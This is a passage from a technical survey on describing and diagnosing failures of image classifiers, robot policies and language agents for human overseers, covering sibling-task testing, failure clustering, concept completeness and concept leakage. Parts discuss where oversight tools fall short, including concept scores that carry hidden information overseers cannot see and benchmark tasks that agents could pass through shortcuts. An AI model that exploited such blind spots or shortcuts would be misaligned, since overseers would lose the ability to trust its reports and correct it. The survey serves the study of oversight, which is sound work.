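Csurka and colleagues counted a sentence as a true failure description only if the model's performance on matching images fell below its overall average by a set margin. In the bad-weather test, every version of the method correctly identified tunnels as a weakness. Every version also picked fog, which described the images accurately, but the model's performance in fog was not far enough below average to count. The versions that used the contrast with easy images missed night, a real weakness, because the nearest easy clusters also contained night scenes, as in the table, while a version without the contrast found night.

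Part of the trouble was that the method used confidence to decide which images were hard, and a model can be confident and wrong. When the researchers split the images by measured performance instead, the contrasting versions identified night but lost some other true descriptions, such as motion blur. The sentence set also matters. The method can't report glare if no sentence mentions it, and similar sentences can compete with each other. One set, written by a language model, included "taken at night", "mesmerizing moonlight" and "enigmatic night", which competed for the three places allotted to each cluster.

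Later methods moved away from a given set of sentences. According to *FailureAtlas* (2025), many researchers turned to tagging images and then searching for combinations of tags with high error rates. But tags handle relations poorly. "Bicycle" and "partly hidden" do not together mean "a bicycle partly hidden by a person", and no set of tags easily expresses "a dumpster that looks like a truck".

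*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has a language model propose whole sentences as hypotheses, some from a short description of the task and others from image captions. A vision-language model then scores how well each object in the data fits each sentence. If a sentence describes a real weakness, errors should become more common as the fit improves. "Very distant cars" failed this test because the error rate showed no consistent trend as the fit improved.

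On a benchmark of weaknesses defined by experts, the method produced 102 sentences. Of these, 74% matched an expert's description, and together the sentences covered 90% of the experts' list. A tag-based method produced 3,666 combinations, of which 36% matched, and covered 71% of the list. A language model judged the matches. The benchmark was also unusually clean, because its makers had replaced all errors outside the experts' list with correct answers.

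The sentences proposed from the task account alone did much better than those drawn from the captions, although combining the two sets worked best. This suggests the method is strongest on failures someone could have guessed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their hypotheses may be incomplete. Still, the descriptions were useful for repair. When the researchers retrained a detector with extra weight on bicycles partly hidden by people, its average precision on bicycles rose to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary retraining.

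### Searching over named conditions

If researchers control the inputs, they can name the conditions first and then look for combinations that cause failure. In *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024) did this for image classifiers with 125 combinations of rotation, darkness and colour saturation. A reinforcement learning agent chose a combination, applied it to an image and received a reward if the classifier got the image wrong, with a larger reward for a confident mistake.

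The search has two modes. In the macroscopic mode, the agent can jump to any combination of conditions, which gives a rough map of where the classifier fails. In the microscopic mode, it starts from a chosen point and changes the conditions in small steps, losing some reward for each step, so it learns how little change is enough to cause a failure. Each region of failure already has a description, such as "dark images turned by 20 degrees", so no one has to interpret the result.

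On AlexNet, an early image classifier, this learned search found 499 failures, compared with 33 for random search and at most 40 for greedy search. On the more accurate EfficientNet, it found 109, compared with 13 for random search. These counts don't measure how many different weaknesses it found. On AlexNet, random search spread its choices almost evenly over the 125 combinations, with an entropy of 6.92 bits out of a possible 6.97. The learned search had an entropy of 5.69 bits, equivalent to an even spread over about 52 combinations. Some of its advantage therefore came from returning to conditions that had already produced failures.

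The study also shows that failure descriptions can go out of date. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, did worst on prompts about a "distinct artist" in a research centre. After the researchers retrained it to fix this, its worst prompts were about a "distinct scientist" in a corporate office.

A search over named conditions can't find a failure whose cause nobody listed. In *RoboMD*, Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024), from the same laboratory, loosened this restriction for robot arms. They trained a network on labelled runs to place conditions with the same outcome close together in a learned space, and let the search move between those conditions without running the robot. The method could then estimate the risk of untried conditions. On 21 new conditions, its accuracy was between 61% and 80% across four simulated tasks. In a separate test, it correctly picked the riskier of two conditions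 about 81% of the time. Vision-language models from 2024 stayed below 60%, but current ones might do much better. Someone still has to suggest the new conditions, because a point in the learned space has no description in words.

### Sibling tasks for language agents

Listing conditions for a language agent is harder because its failures depend on both the task and what it has already done. ProbeAgent, published in November 2026, therefore starts from an explanation of one failed run and builds new tasks to test that explanation.

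Huang and colleagues began with 14 tasks from 10 benchmarks, in areas such as coding, spreadsheets, customer service and law. A language model turned these into new tasks, each with a working environment, an automatic checker and a reference solution. Because a faulty task would produce false failures, they first checked that the reference solution passed and that doing nothing failed. A separate session of the model then reviewed each task. Over 1,451 rounds of building, the first check rejected 349 candidates and the review another 638, most often because a shortcut could earn a pass. In a manual audit of 20 of the remaining tasks, six had a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format.

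When an agent fails, a language model writes a four-part explanation. In Huang and colleagues' main example, an agent computes a total but stops without saving the required report.

| Part of the explanation | In the example |
|---|---|
| Action: what the agent did wrong or left out | It did not save the report |
| Place: where in the task this happened | After computing the total |
| Trigger: the condition under which the error arises | The task requires a file |
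| Correction: what the agent should have done | Write the report to the file |

The language model tests the explanation by building sibling tasks, which keep the trigger but change the setting. If the original task was to analyse a CSV table, a sibling might be to query a database and save the result as JSON. The same agent attempts each sibling, and a language model judges whether it makes the same error.

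Suppose the agent attempts three sibling tasks. In the database task, it finds the answer but never saves it. In a spreadsheet task, it tries to save the file but the write fails. This doesn't count as a recurrence because the agent did take the missing action. In a third task, it again stops without saving. The error has recurred in two of the three tasks.

With ρ for the number of siblings in which the error recurs and m for the number tested, the rule is:

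- **Agent behaviour:** m ≥ 3 and ρ/m ≥ 2/3.
- **Weak:** m ≥ 3 and ρ/m is above 0 but below 2/3.
- **Task-specific:** m ≥ 3 and ρ = 0.
- **Unverified:** m < 3.

The missing file only just qualifies as agent behaviour. An agent can meet the rule without usually forgetting to save, because the search gives it three attempts at each task and one error in three is enough for that sibling to count. If an agent made the error at random in a third of its attempts, it would make it at least once in about 70% of siblings and would meet the two-thirds rule about 79% of the time.

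The test also has no matching tasks that lack the trigger, so it can't distinguish an agent that stops too early on every kind of task from one that does so only when it has to deliver a file. The researchers would need such tasks to show that the trigger matters.

Most explanations failed to generalise even so. Of 239 proposed explanations, 119 reached sibling testing.

| Result of sibling tests | Explanations |
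|---|---|
| Agent behaviour | 20 |
| Weak | 26 |
| Task-specific | 48 |
| Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 |

Only 20 of the 94 fully tested explanations met the rule. A convincing explanation of one failed run is therefore a poor guide to what the agent will do on the next task, at least until someone has tested it.

### Descriptions that exclude look-alikes

To find errors that several runs share, Huang and colleagues turned each explanation into a vector and measured how similar each pair was. They linked very similar pairs automatically and, for many of the doubtful pairs, used a language model to judge whether the two failures had the same cause.

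Links alone are not enough. If failure A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up together even when A and C have little in common. Each group K with more than one failure therefore has to pass a further test:

(average similarity within K) − (highest similarity between a member of K and an outsider) ≥ 0.02

Suppose the three pairs in a group have similarities of 0.70, 0.66 and 0.62, an average of 0.66. If the closest outsider's similarity is 0.63, the margin is 0.03 and the method keeps the group. If it is 0.65, the margin is 0.01 and the method removes the weakest links until the group splits. In an experiment on 961 failures with a stricter margin, dropping this test reduced the number of groups from 505 to 23, one of which held 650 failures.

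A language model then writes a description for each group. The description must be true of every failure in the group and false of the 15 most similar failures outside it. In the example, "stops after computing without delivering the required file" covers the missing report and the unsaved database result. It excludes the spreadsheet run, where the agent tried to save and the write failed. "The required file is missing" would be a worse description because it also covers the spreadsheet run.

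Huang and colleagues applied the method to 22 agent configurations, each a combination of a language model and the software that runs it. They collected 1,244 failures in 565 groups and obtained acceptable descriptions for 536 of the groups. One description, shortened here, is that when the task calls for a JSON file, the agent keeps researching until the run ends and never creates the file. Four failures by agents based on Grok 4.5 and Qwen3.8-Max supported this description.

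Two annotators checked a sample of 30 failures, each shown once with its assigned description and once with a similar description from another group. On average, they accepted 90.0% of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83.3% of the alternatives. With only 30 failures, either true rate could be ten points lower. The sample also contained only failures that the system had matched to a description, so it doesn't show how many failures have no suitable description. The annotators also didn't have to use the descriptions to predict anything, which is how studies of human users test descriptions.

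This human check is especially important because one model, GPT-5.6-sol, did nearly everything else. It built and reviewed the tasks, explained the failures, judged which ones matched, and wrote and checked the descriptions. It was also one of the models under test, so it diagnosed some of its own failures. If it consistently mistakes one kind of error for another, it will probably do so both when writing and when judging, so its descriptions and judgments will agree even though both are wrong.

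The 536 descriptions do not represent 536 recurring weaknesses, because 361 of the 565 groups contained a single failure and 404 were not linked to any sibling test. Only 33 groups had a linked test that met the rule for agent behaviour. The number of groups is also a poor measure of an agent's reliability, because each search followed its own path. GLM-5 had 35 groups and its successor GLM-5.2 had six, but when both attempted the same tasks, the difference in their failure rates was not statistically significant.

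### Diagnosing a single run

An overseer with one failed run may only want to know where it went wrong. Bi, Gao and colleagues built AgentScope for this purpose in *Diagnosing with Insights* (September 2026). It uses a fixed list of ten failure types in three groups: reasoning, control of the run, and action.

AgentScope first turns the run into a graph, called the behavioural abstraction, so that the language model doesn't have to search a long raw transcript. Each step becomes a node that records its purpose, the agent's reasoning, the action and any sign that the agent thought it had finished. The edges show which steps depend on which. Bi and colleagues define a condition for each failure type that a sound run should satisfy. For "action mismatch", every action has to fit the purpose stated in the step before it. A language model checks each condition on the relevant steps and keeps all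 the violations. A final pass over the whole run selects the violation that best explains the bad outcome.

The table compares AgentScope with the best result from simply prompting the same model, GPT-5.1, to find the mistake.

| Test | AgentScope | Simple prompt |
|---|---|---|
| AgentErrata, correct step | 31.4% | 3.6% |
| AgentErrata, correct type | 45.9% | 18.2% |
| Who&When, automatically generated agents, correct step | 25.4% | 25.4% |
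| Who&When, hand-built agents, correct step | 22.4% | 24.1% |

AgentScope did far better on AgentErrata, a set of 303 runs that Bi and colleagues made by inserting faults into successful ones. The faults were of the same ten types that AgentScope checks for, which surely raised its scores. The scoring of fault types is also lenient, because a run counts as correct if any of the predicted types is right.

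On Who&When, an existing collection of 184 failed runs, AgentScope beat simple prompts with two models but lost its advantage with GPT-5.1. Bi and colleagues' explanation is that Who&When marks the first mistake, while AgentScope looks for the most damaging one, which may come later in the same chain of events. In each of the three tests that required naming the step, AgentScope named the wrong one in more than two thirds of the runs.

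For the run with the missing report, a correct AgentScope diagnosis would consist of the final step and the type "premature termination". A developer would then know where to look, but an overseer couldn't use the diagnosis to predict which future tasks might fail in the same way, because the same type covers an agent that gives up halfway through a calculation. ProbeAgent's description is more useful for prediction because it includes a condition, the need to deliver a file, that someone can check before the agent starts.

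### One pattern, several possible causes

Even a description that passes every sibling test identifies a pattern in behaviour, not its internal cause. The agent that never saves its report may have lost track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier. It may have learned in training that stating an answer completes a task, or it may represent the file as already saved. Any of these causes would produce the same record, and any could lead the agent to repeat the error in every sibling.

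The difference matters for fixing the problem and predicting how far it extends. If the agent loses track of instructions, it will probably also forget other requirements in long tasks. If it treats stating an answer as finishing, short tasks will be just as risky. Notes written from internal features are one attempt to distinguish these cases, but further behavioural tests can also help. An overseer could repeat the instruction to save the file just before the agent finishes. If the agent then saves it, the first explanation becomes more likely, although a reminder might also change the behaviour of an agent that had learned to stop too soon.

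## Concept completeness: what a description misses when the vocabulary is too small

A failure description can only use the concepts in its vocabulary. If the cause of a failure isn't among them, the best available description will use another concept that happened to occur alongside the cause. Completeness is the degree to which a vocabulary contains the information that matters.

### Glare described as transparency

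Suppose a robot arm fails exactly when glare falls on the object, because the glare hides the object's edges from the camera. The vocabulary includes "the object is transparent" but no concept for glare. In 100 recorded runs, most of the transparent objects happened to be near a window.

| Object | Glare (arm fails) | No glare (arm succeeds) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent | 30 | 10 | 40 |
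| Other | 10 | 50 | 60 |

The description "the arm fails on transparent objects" has a precision and a recall of 30/40 = 0.75, but knowing whether the object is transparent removes only about a quarter of the uncertainty over whether a run fails. Since 40 of the 100 runs fail, the outcome has an entropy of 0.97 bits. The entropy is 0.81 bits for runs with transparent objects and 0.65 bits for the others, which leaves an average of 0.4 × 0.81 + 0.6 × 0.65 ≈ 0.71 bits.

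Now someone rearranges the room, and glare falls on 20% of the transparent objects and 20% of the others. The arm hasn't changed, but the description's precision drops to 0.20, which is also the overall failure rate, so using the description to decide when to stop the arm is no better than stopping it at random. With the same mix of objects, recall drops to 0.40.

Transparency was a stand-in for glare. The precision of a stand-in depends on how often it occurs with the real cause, and that can change even if the agent doesn't. A stand-in also suggests the wrong repair. A blind would have helped the arm by the window, but replacing the transparent objects with opaque ones would not have. The Pong agent similarly relied on a stand-in when it followed the enemy's paddle instead of the ball.

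A nearly perfect stand-in is harder to spot. If glare had fallen on all 40 transparent objects and on nothing else, transparency would have accounted for all 0.97 bits, but precision would still have dropped to 0.20 after the move. A measure of completeness therefore applies only to the runs used to calculate it. To tell the two concepts apart, an overseer needs runs where one occurs without the other, such as a run with a transparent object in the shade.

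### Two measures of completeness

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, define a completeness score for a trained classifier. Each concept is a direction in the activations of one layer, and its score measures how closely the input matches that direction. A small network learns to rebuild the layer's activation from the concept scores alone, and the rest of the original model turns the rebuilt activation into a prediction. The completeness score is

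η = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_model − A_chance)

where A_concepts is the best accuracy anyone can reach in this way, A_model is the accuracy of the original model and A_chance is the accuracy of random guessing. A score of 0 means the concepts are no better than chance, and 1 means they are enough to match the full model's accuracy.

The same formula applies to failures. In the glare example, predicting failure for transparent objects and success for the rest is right in 80 of 100 runs. Guessing would be right in 50 and a perfect predictor in 100, so η is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

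In one of Yeh and colleagues' tests, a model judged whether film reviews were positive or negative and was right 90% of the time. Four concepts had a completeness score of 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%. One concept covered direct criticism, with words such as "awful" and "waste", and another covered strong praise.

A vocabulary can have a completeness score η of 0 when it is missing only one concept, so it isn't safe to judge concepts one at a time. Suppose a model answers "yes" when an odd number of independent yes-or-no concepts are true. Someone who knows all but one of them still has only a 50% chance of predicting the answer, so η is 0. Adding the last concept raises η to 1.

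The score has a weakness for anyone studying failures, because both accuracies measure agreement with the correct answer, not with the model. The film-review model and its reconstruction are each wrong on about one review in ten, but they could be wrong on completely different reviews. The concepts would then score highly without explaining any of the model's errors.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, states completeness in terms of information:

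I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0

Here X is the input, C is the true values of the concepts and Y is the outcome. The expression measures how much more someone who already knew the concepts would learn about the outcome from the input. In the glare example, the camera image shows the glare and would remove all remaining uncertainty, so the value is 0.71 bits.

Failures can be unpredictable even when the value is near zero. If a worn motor drops one object in ten at random, a vocabulary can be complete without helping to predict which object will fall. The definition also covers only what the agent observes. If heavy mugs slip and the camera can't show weight, a vocabulary without weight may count as complete, although an overseer who weighed the mugs could predict the failures.

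This quantity is hard to compute for images, but an overseer can train one failure predictor on the concepts and another on the full input or activation. If the second predicts failures better on new runs, the vocabulary is missing something. Ahmed and colleagues in effect ran this test on π0.5 and found that named features predicted failures as well as the whole activation. A tie is weaker evidence about the vocabulary, because the second predictor may have had too little data.

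### Completeness for decisions and for failures

The outcome Y can be the agent's next action or whether the run fails, and a vocabulary can be complete for one but not the other.

Two concept scores determine every action of the hypothetical arm that spills soup, so its vocabulary is complete for its decisions. Neither score indicates whether the bowl is full, so the vocabulary is still incomplete for its failures.

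If the only concept is "glare falls on the object" and a robot arm fails exactly when there is glare, that concept predicts every failure but not whether the arm will move left, move right or close its gripper at a given step.

A strict concept bottleneck is always complete for its own decisions, because those decisions can depend only on its concepts. This completeness should not reassure an overseer about failures.

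### Missing concepts that corrections can't supply

*Measuring What Matters* shows the effect of a missing concept under controlled conditions. In its artificial robot images, seven concepts determine a robot's type, including whether its feet are pointy or flat. The researchers also tried the 12 concepts that annotators might list after seeing a sample. This list replaced "pointy or flat" with the six specific foot types in the training images. In the test images, 40% of the robots had one of four foot types that were not in the training images.

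| Vocabulary, with every concept corrected | Accuracy on familiar foot types | Accuracy on new foot types |
|---|---|---|
| The 7 true concepts | 93% | 91% |
| The 12 listed concepts | 92% | 77% |

When a robot has a new type of foot, all six concepts about feet are correctly marked false. An overseer who checked every score would find nothing to correct, and the model would still often be wrong. The longer vocabulary was less complete because its concepts were too specific to cover new cases. Even with perfect corrections, the model was right about 86% of the time overall, compared with 88% for an ordinary network without concepts.

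Three designs that pass extra image information alongside the concepts did not beat the ordinary network either. In one of them, a probe trained on robots with new foot types distinguished pointy feet from flat ones 99% of the time, while probes trained on the familiar types were only 30% to 90% accurate on the new ones. The model had kept the information, but in a form it couldn't use after training only on familiar types.

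Espinosa Zarlenga argues that incomplete vocabularies are normal because labelling many concepts is expensive and nobody can know in advance which ones a future task will need. Language models can propose concepts cheaply, but models built on these lists are usually less accurate than ordinary networks. A strict bottleneck with only 22 attributes recognised birds correctly 48% of the time. Many designs make up for missing concepts by letting the concept scores carry extra information, which is called leakage.

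Another idea is to add an extra, unlabelled score and hope that it comes to represent the missing concept. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) tried this on a small task with three concepts, two of them labelled. It concluded that incomplete vocabularies cast doubt on whether bottlenecks are interpretable.

### Choosing concepts for a sequence of decisions

An agent's action may only bring reward many steps later, so a useful test of its concepts has to account for future rewards. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (April 2026) proposes that a concept matters if dropping it would merge states that need different actions. The invented Q-values (estimates of future reward) below show why the soup arm needs a concept for whether the bowl is full.

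| State | Lift quickly | Lift slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Full bowl | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Empty bowl | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The distance between two states is the largest difference in Q-value for any action:

D(s₁, s₂) = max over a of |Q(s₁, a) − Q(s₂, a)|

For the two bowls, the distance D is 0.8. The abstraction error ε is the largest distance between any two states with the same concept values. Without the concept "the bowl is full", ε is at least 0.8. Dropping the bowl's colour would not increase ε if red and blue bowls have the same Q-values.

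This measure can also detect failures the agent can't avoid. If the arm fails under glare whatever it does, glare lowers every Q-value without changing the best action, so merging states with and without glare increases ε. This works only if the reward penalises the failure and the Q-values describe the agent the overseer is studying.

The paper's selection algorithm chooses at most k concepts from a list of candidates:

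1. Run a trained policy, record the states it visits and estimate their Q-values.
2. Calculate the distance between each pair of states.
3. Find the concepts that minimise the total distance between the pairs they fail to separate, while separating at least 75% of the pairs in which the policy acts differently.

An optimisation program solves the third step. This is practical because agents reach few of the possible combinations of concepts. In Pong, 228 candidate concepts could give 2²²⁸ combinations, but 200,000 steps of play produced only 1,951.

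In each of five test environments, the algorithm selected a quarter of the candidate concepts. The alternatives were choosing concepts at random, choosing those that vary most, and choosing those that best account for differences in Q-values one at a time. With true concept values, the algorithm's policies beat the best alternative by 159% in Cart-Pole, 44% in simulated insulin dosing, 28% in a grid world with a locked door and 5% in Boxing, but did poorly in Pong. When a network had to predict the concepts from images, the algorithm was the best or close to the best in all four environments tested.

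Some of its choices also make sense to a person. In the grid world, it picked three of the four concepts for the direction the agent faces, which two of the simpler methods left out. On the bird photographs, it recovered the 112 attributes that earlier researchers had picked by hand from 312, but choosing the attributes that vary most recovered them too.

The algorithm can't select a concept that nobody listed, and it may also leave out one that matters for a rare failure. Suppose there is room for one more concept, and one candidate would separate a single pair of states at distance 0.8, while another would separate ten pairs at distance 0.1 each. The algorithm picks the second because it removes a total distance of 1.0 instead of 0.8, and ε stays at 0.8. If one state in the first pair leads to a safe run and the other to a disaster, an overseer would want the first concept.

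The researchers prove that the algorithm finds the smallest possible ε if it separates pairs strictly in order of distance and has no 75% rule. They dropped the ordering in their experiments because it made the Cart-Pole policies worse, so the proof doesn't cover the version they tested.

They also give a limit on how much reward a policy can lose by using only the selected concepts:

V*(s) − V_c(s) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)²

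V*(s) is the expected total reward from state s under the best policy, and V_c(s) is the same quantity for the best policy that uses only the concepts. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ.

Suppose γ is 0.9, each reward is between 0 and 1, and ε is 0.05. The limit on the loss is then 0.1/0.01 = 10, which is also the largest possible total reward (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …). The formula therefore rules out no possible loss, even though an error of 0.05 is just 0.5% of the possible range. To guarantee a loss of no more than 1, ε would have to be 0.005 or less. The experiments are much better evidence that the selected concepts are useful.

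### What a completeness guarantee covers

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, prove a more general result about concepts that researchers extract from a trained model. It applies to methods with a decoder, such as sparse autoencoders, which can rebuild an activation from its concepts. The September paper defines three errors, each a root-mean-square average over a set of inputs:

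- **Reconstruction error (RE):** the distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one.
- **Fidelity error (FE):** the change in the model's output when it continues from the rebuilt activation.
- **Model completeness error (MCE):** the smallest error with which any function of the concepts could reproduce the model's output.

They satisfy

MCE ≤ FE ≤ L × RE

where L is the most that the rest of the model can magnify a difference between two activations. If L is 3 and the reconstruction error is 0.1, the fidelity error is at most 0.3. The completeness error can't be larger than the fidelity error, because continuing from the rebuilt activation is one way of reproducing the output from the concepts. This is helpful because researchers can measure the reconstruction error directly, whereas they can't try every possible function.

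These errors measure how closely the concepts match the model's own outputs, including its wrong ones, which Yeh and colleagues' score does not do. The errors are therefore better suited to studying failures.

Kůr and colleagues checked the result on ResNet-50, an image classifier, with five ways of extracting concepts. The fidelity error was about a quarter of its limit just before the final layer and about a tenth at an earlier point. When they trained other functions to reproduce the outputs from the same concepts, the error fell by at most about 9%.

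The guarantee doesn't show that a person can understand the concepts or use them to predict the model. A method that copied the activation unchanged would have zero error on all three measures and explain nothing. The guarantee doesn't cover ordinary probes because they have no decoder, and concept bottlenecks satisfy it trivially.

Averages can also hide rare failures. If the reproduced output is off by 1 on one input in 10,000 and exact on the rest, the root-mean-square error is only 0.01. The failure the overseer cares about could occur on that one input. The measured error also depends on the inputs used, so a small error in the original room doesn't guarantee a small error after someone moves the objects.

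### The cost of longer vocabularies

Adding the right concepts makes a vocabulary more complete, but it also gives people more to read and check. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) measured this burden with 125 online participants. Some marked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts were present in photographs. A formula used their answers to predict which of four scene types the model had chosen.

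| Concepts | Median time per image | Present concepts that people recognised | Correct predictions of the model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |

The researchers included only images for which the formula would be right if people marked every concept correctly. The gap between about 64% and 100% therefore came entirely from people misjudging the concepts. The paper recommends using fewer than 32 concepts. This limit may be too strict for failure descriptions, since a reader would usually need to check only the one or two concepts a description mentions.

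Longer lists can also contain more mistakes. *Clarity* (2026) gives an example in which one method selected 20 concepts for an image, 10 of them correct, and another selected 54, 11 of them correct. The second list has one more correct concept and 33 more wrong ones.

One compromise is to keep a large vocabulary but use few of its concepts in each description. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, search for the smallest sets of concepts that preserve an image classifier's prediction after they erase every other listed concept from the activation. For some pictures of ships, "harbour" was enough. They also look for the smallest sets whose erasure changes the prediction. For misclassified images, these sets can show which concepts to remove to correct the error. A few short sets covered most of the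 images in each group they studied.

However, a sufficient set of concepts doesn't prove that the vocabulary is complete. One of the erasure methods that Canizales and colleagues use keeps the rest of the activation as close to the original as possible. Information that no listed concept covers can therefore remain and support the prediction, even though "harbour" alone appears to account for it.

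### When no concept fits

A description limited to a fixed list of concepts will name one of them even when none fits. The notes from MIND, Ahmed and colleagues' monitor for robot policies, often gave the wrong type of failure, partly because its concepts covered too few phases of the task. It is better to include an "unexplained" option and report how many failures fall under it.

The runs that a description gets wrong are the best place to look for a missing concept. In the glare example, these are the 10 failures with opaque objects, all of which have glare, and the 10 successes with transparent objects, none of which do. A person watching those 20 recordings would have a good chance of noticing the glare, and could then add it to the vocabulary and test the new description on further runs.

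If the cause is still unknown, the description should give the counts and the conditions, for example: "The arm failed in 30 of 40 runs with transparent objects and in 10 of 60 other runs. Most of the variation is unexplained. The transparent objects were mostly near the window." The last sentence is useful even if nobody has thought of glare, because the overseer can see from it that the pattern might not hold elsewhere in the room.

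The description should also come with recordings of typical failures. In the study with 125 participants, one group saw ten example images for each scene type instead of concepts. They correctly predicted the model's choice 60.0% of the time, slightly less often than the groups with concepts, and took just 11.6 seconds per image.

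## Concept leakage: when a score carries more than its name says

Concept leakage is information in a concept's score beyond what the concept's true value contains. When a vocabulary lacks a concept the task needs, the missing information can still reach the decision through other concepts' scores. This can make an agent more accurate, but an overseer who reads each score as "true" or "false" can't see the extra information.

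### A score that hides a coin flip

Suppose a robot arm has to put each bowl on one of two shelves, and a fair coin in view of the camera shows which shelf is right. The vocabulary has a single concept, "the bowl is transparent", which is true of half the bowls and has nothing to do with the coin. After training, the network produces these scores:

| Bowl transparent? | Coin | Score | Right shelf |
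|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Heads | 0.9 | Left |
| Yes | Tails | 0.8 | Right |
| No | Heads | 0.1 | Left |
| No | Tails | 0.2 | Right |

An overseer who counts any score above 0.5 as "true" reads the concept correctly every time. The policy also uses the score to read the coin, going left when the score is close to 0 or 1 and right otherwise, so it always picks the correct shelf. A list of "true" and "false" readings would not explain its choices.

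Corrections also go wrong. If the overseer changes a score of 0.8 to 1 because the bowl really is transparent, the arm puts the bowl on the left when it belongs on the right. The concept is true at either score, but the 0.8 also carried information about the coin, which the change erased.

### Two measures of leakage

Concept-task leakage (CTL) compares what a score reveals about the right answer with what the true concept reveals. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, give this formula, which they take from earlier work:

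CTL = max(0, (I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y))

Here ĉ is the score, c is the true value of the concept and y is the correct answer. I is mutual information and H is entropy. For the arm, the correct shelf has an entropy of 1 bit. The score determines the correct shelf, so I(ĉ; y) is 1 bit. True transparency is independent of the correct shelf, so I(c; y) is 0. CTL is therefore (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the highest possible value.

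Rounding the scores turns 0.9 and 0.8 into 1, and 0.1 and 0.2 into 0. The rounded score equals the true concept, so CTL falls to 0. The policy now picks the right shelf only half the time, the same as guessing, which shows that it had relied entirely on the leaked information to do better than chance.

Inter-concept leakage (ICL) compares what two scores reveal about each other with what the two true concepts reveal about each other:

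ICL = max(0, (I(ĉ₁; ĉ₂) − I(c₁; c₂)) / √(H(ĉ₁) H(ĉ₂)))

Suppose the arm has a second, unrelated concept, "the bowl is large", whose score encodes the same coin in the same way. Each score has four equally likely values, so its entropy is 2 bits. The two scores share 1 bit of information, which is the coin, and the true concepts share none, so ICL is 1/√(2 × 2) = 0.5.

Both measures can miss a leak that is split between two scores. Suppose one score also encodes a second, irrelevant coin, and the other also encodes whether the two coins match. Neither score alone carries information about the shelf or about the other score, so CTL and ICL are both 0, but a policy that combines the scores can still identify the right shelf.

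A measure based on accuracy would catch this case. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy anyone could reach from the true concepts. For the arm, leakage is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. But outside artificial tasks, researchers have to estimate the best possible accuracy.

### How researchers found the leaks

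Leakage became a recognised problem in 2021, a year after Koh and colleagues revived concept bottlenecks. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used the same knee x-rays but trained each bottleneck with only one of the ten concepts. They compared each model with a predictor given that concept's true value.

A clean score can provide no more than the concept's true value, so the bottleneck should not have done much better than the predictors given true values. But when the concept part and the decision part were trained jointly, the typical error was 0.44 to 0.50 grades, depending on the concept, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for those predictors. A joint model with all ten concepts had an error of 0.42, only slightly lower, so a single score already carried most of the model's information about the knee. When the concept part was trained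 first, or the two parts were trained independently, the errors were much closer to those of the true-value predictors.

Margeloiu and colleagues also made heat maps for bird attributes. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg. This evidence is weaker, partly because, as they acknowledge, heat maps may not suit concept bottlenecks. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) points out another problem: every bird of a species had the same attribute labels in this data. A network could therefore score leg colour correctly by recognising the species.

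Margeloiu and colleagues suggested training the two parts independently. A month later, *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* showed that training the concept part separately from the task does not by itself prevent leakage. The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images and trained a network to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the true value of both was always "no". They then froze that network and trained a second one to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. It was right 69% of the time, although the true concept values would have allowed only 50%. The scores varied slightly with the shape of the digit, and the second network learned to use those variations.

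An incomplete vocabulary made leakage worse. In another test, the task was to decide whether at least two of three hidden numbers were positive, but the vocabulary covered only the first two. A predictor given the true values of both concepts had an AUROC of 0.875, while a jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999. Each of the bottleneck's two scores predicted the sign of the third number with an AUROC of about 0.75, compared with the 0.5 expected from a score without leakage.

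In some later designs, the names of the concepts hardly affect accuracy. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) examined image classifiers that use one linear step to compute concept scores from an image's features and another to compute the answer from the scores. Two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one, so with enough concepts, the model can do whatever it would have done without them. Such models classified images of 100 kinds of object with more than 85% accuracy even when their "concepts" were random strings such as "yeoxs" or words from Roman law. Adding a non-linear step before the scores made accuracy depend on the choice of concepts.

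### Why ordinary training leaves room for leaks

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that these leaks follow from the training objective. The objective trains each score to predict its concept but doesn't penalise extra information. In principle, a score could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective.

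In the coin example, the leak barely raises the concept loss. With log loss, scoring every transparent bowl at 0.9 gives a loss of −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. Alternating between 0.9 and 0.8 raises the average to about 0.16, and the same holds for opaque bowls. That adds about 0.06 to the concept loss, but it cuts the loss on the choice of shelf from 0.69, the loss from guessing, to almost nothing. Joint training will therefore produce the leak unless λ, the weight on the concept loss, is above about 12. Even then, the network could use 0.99 and 0.98 instead, which encode the coin just as well and add only about a tenth as much loss.

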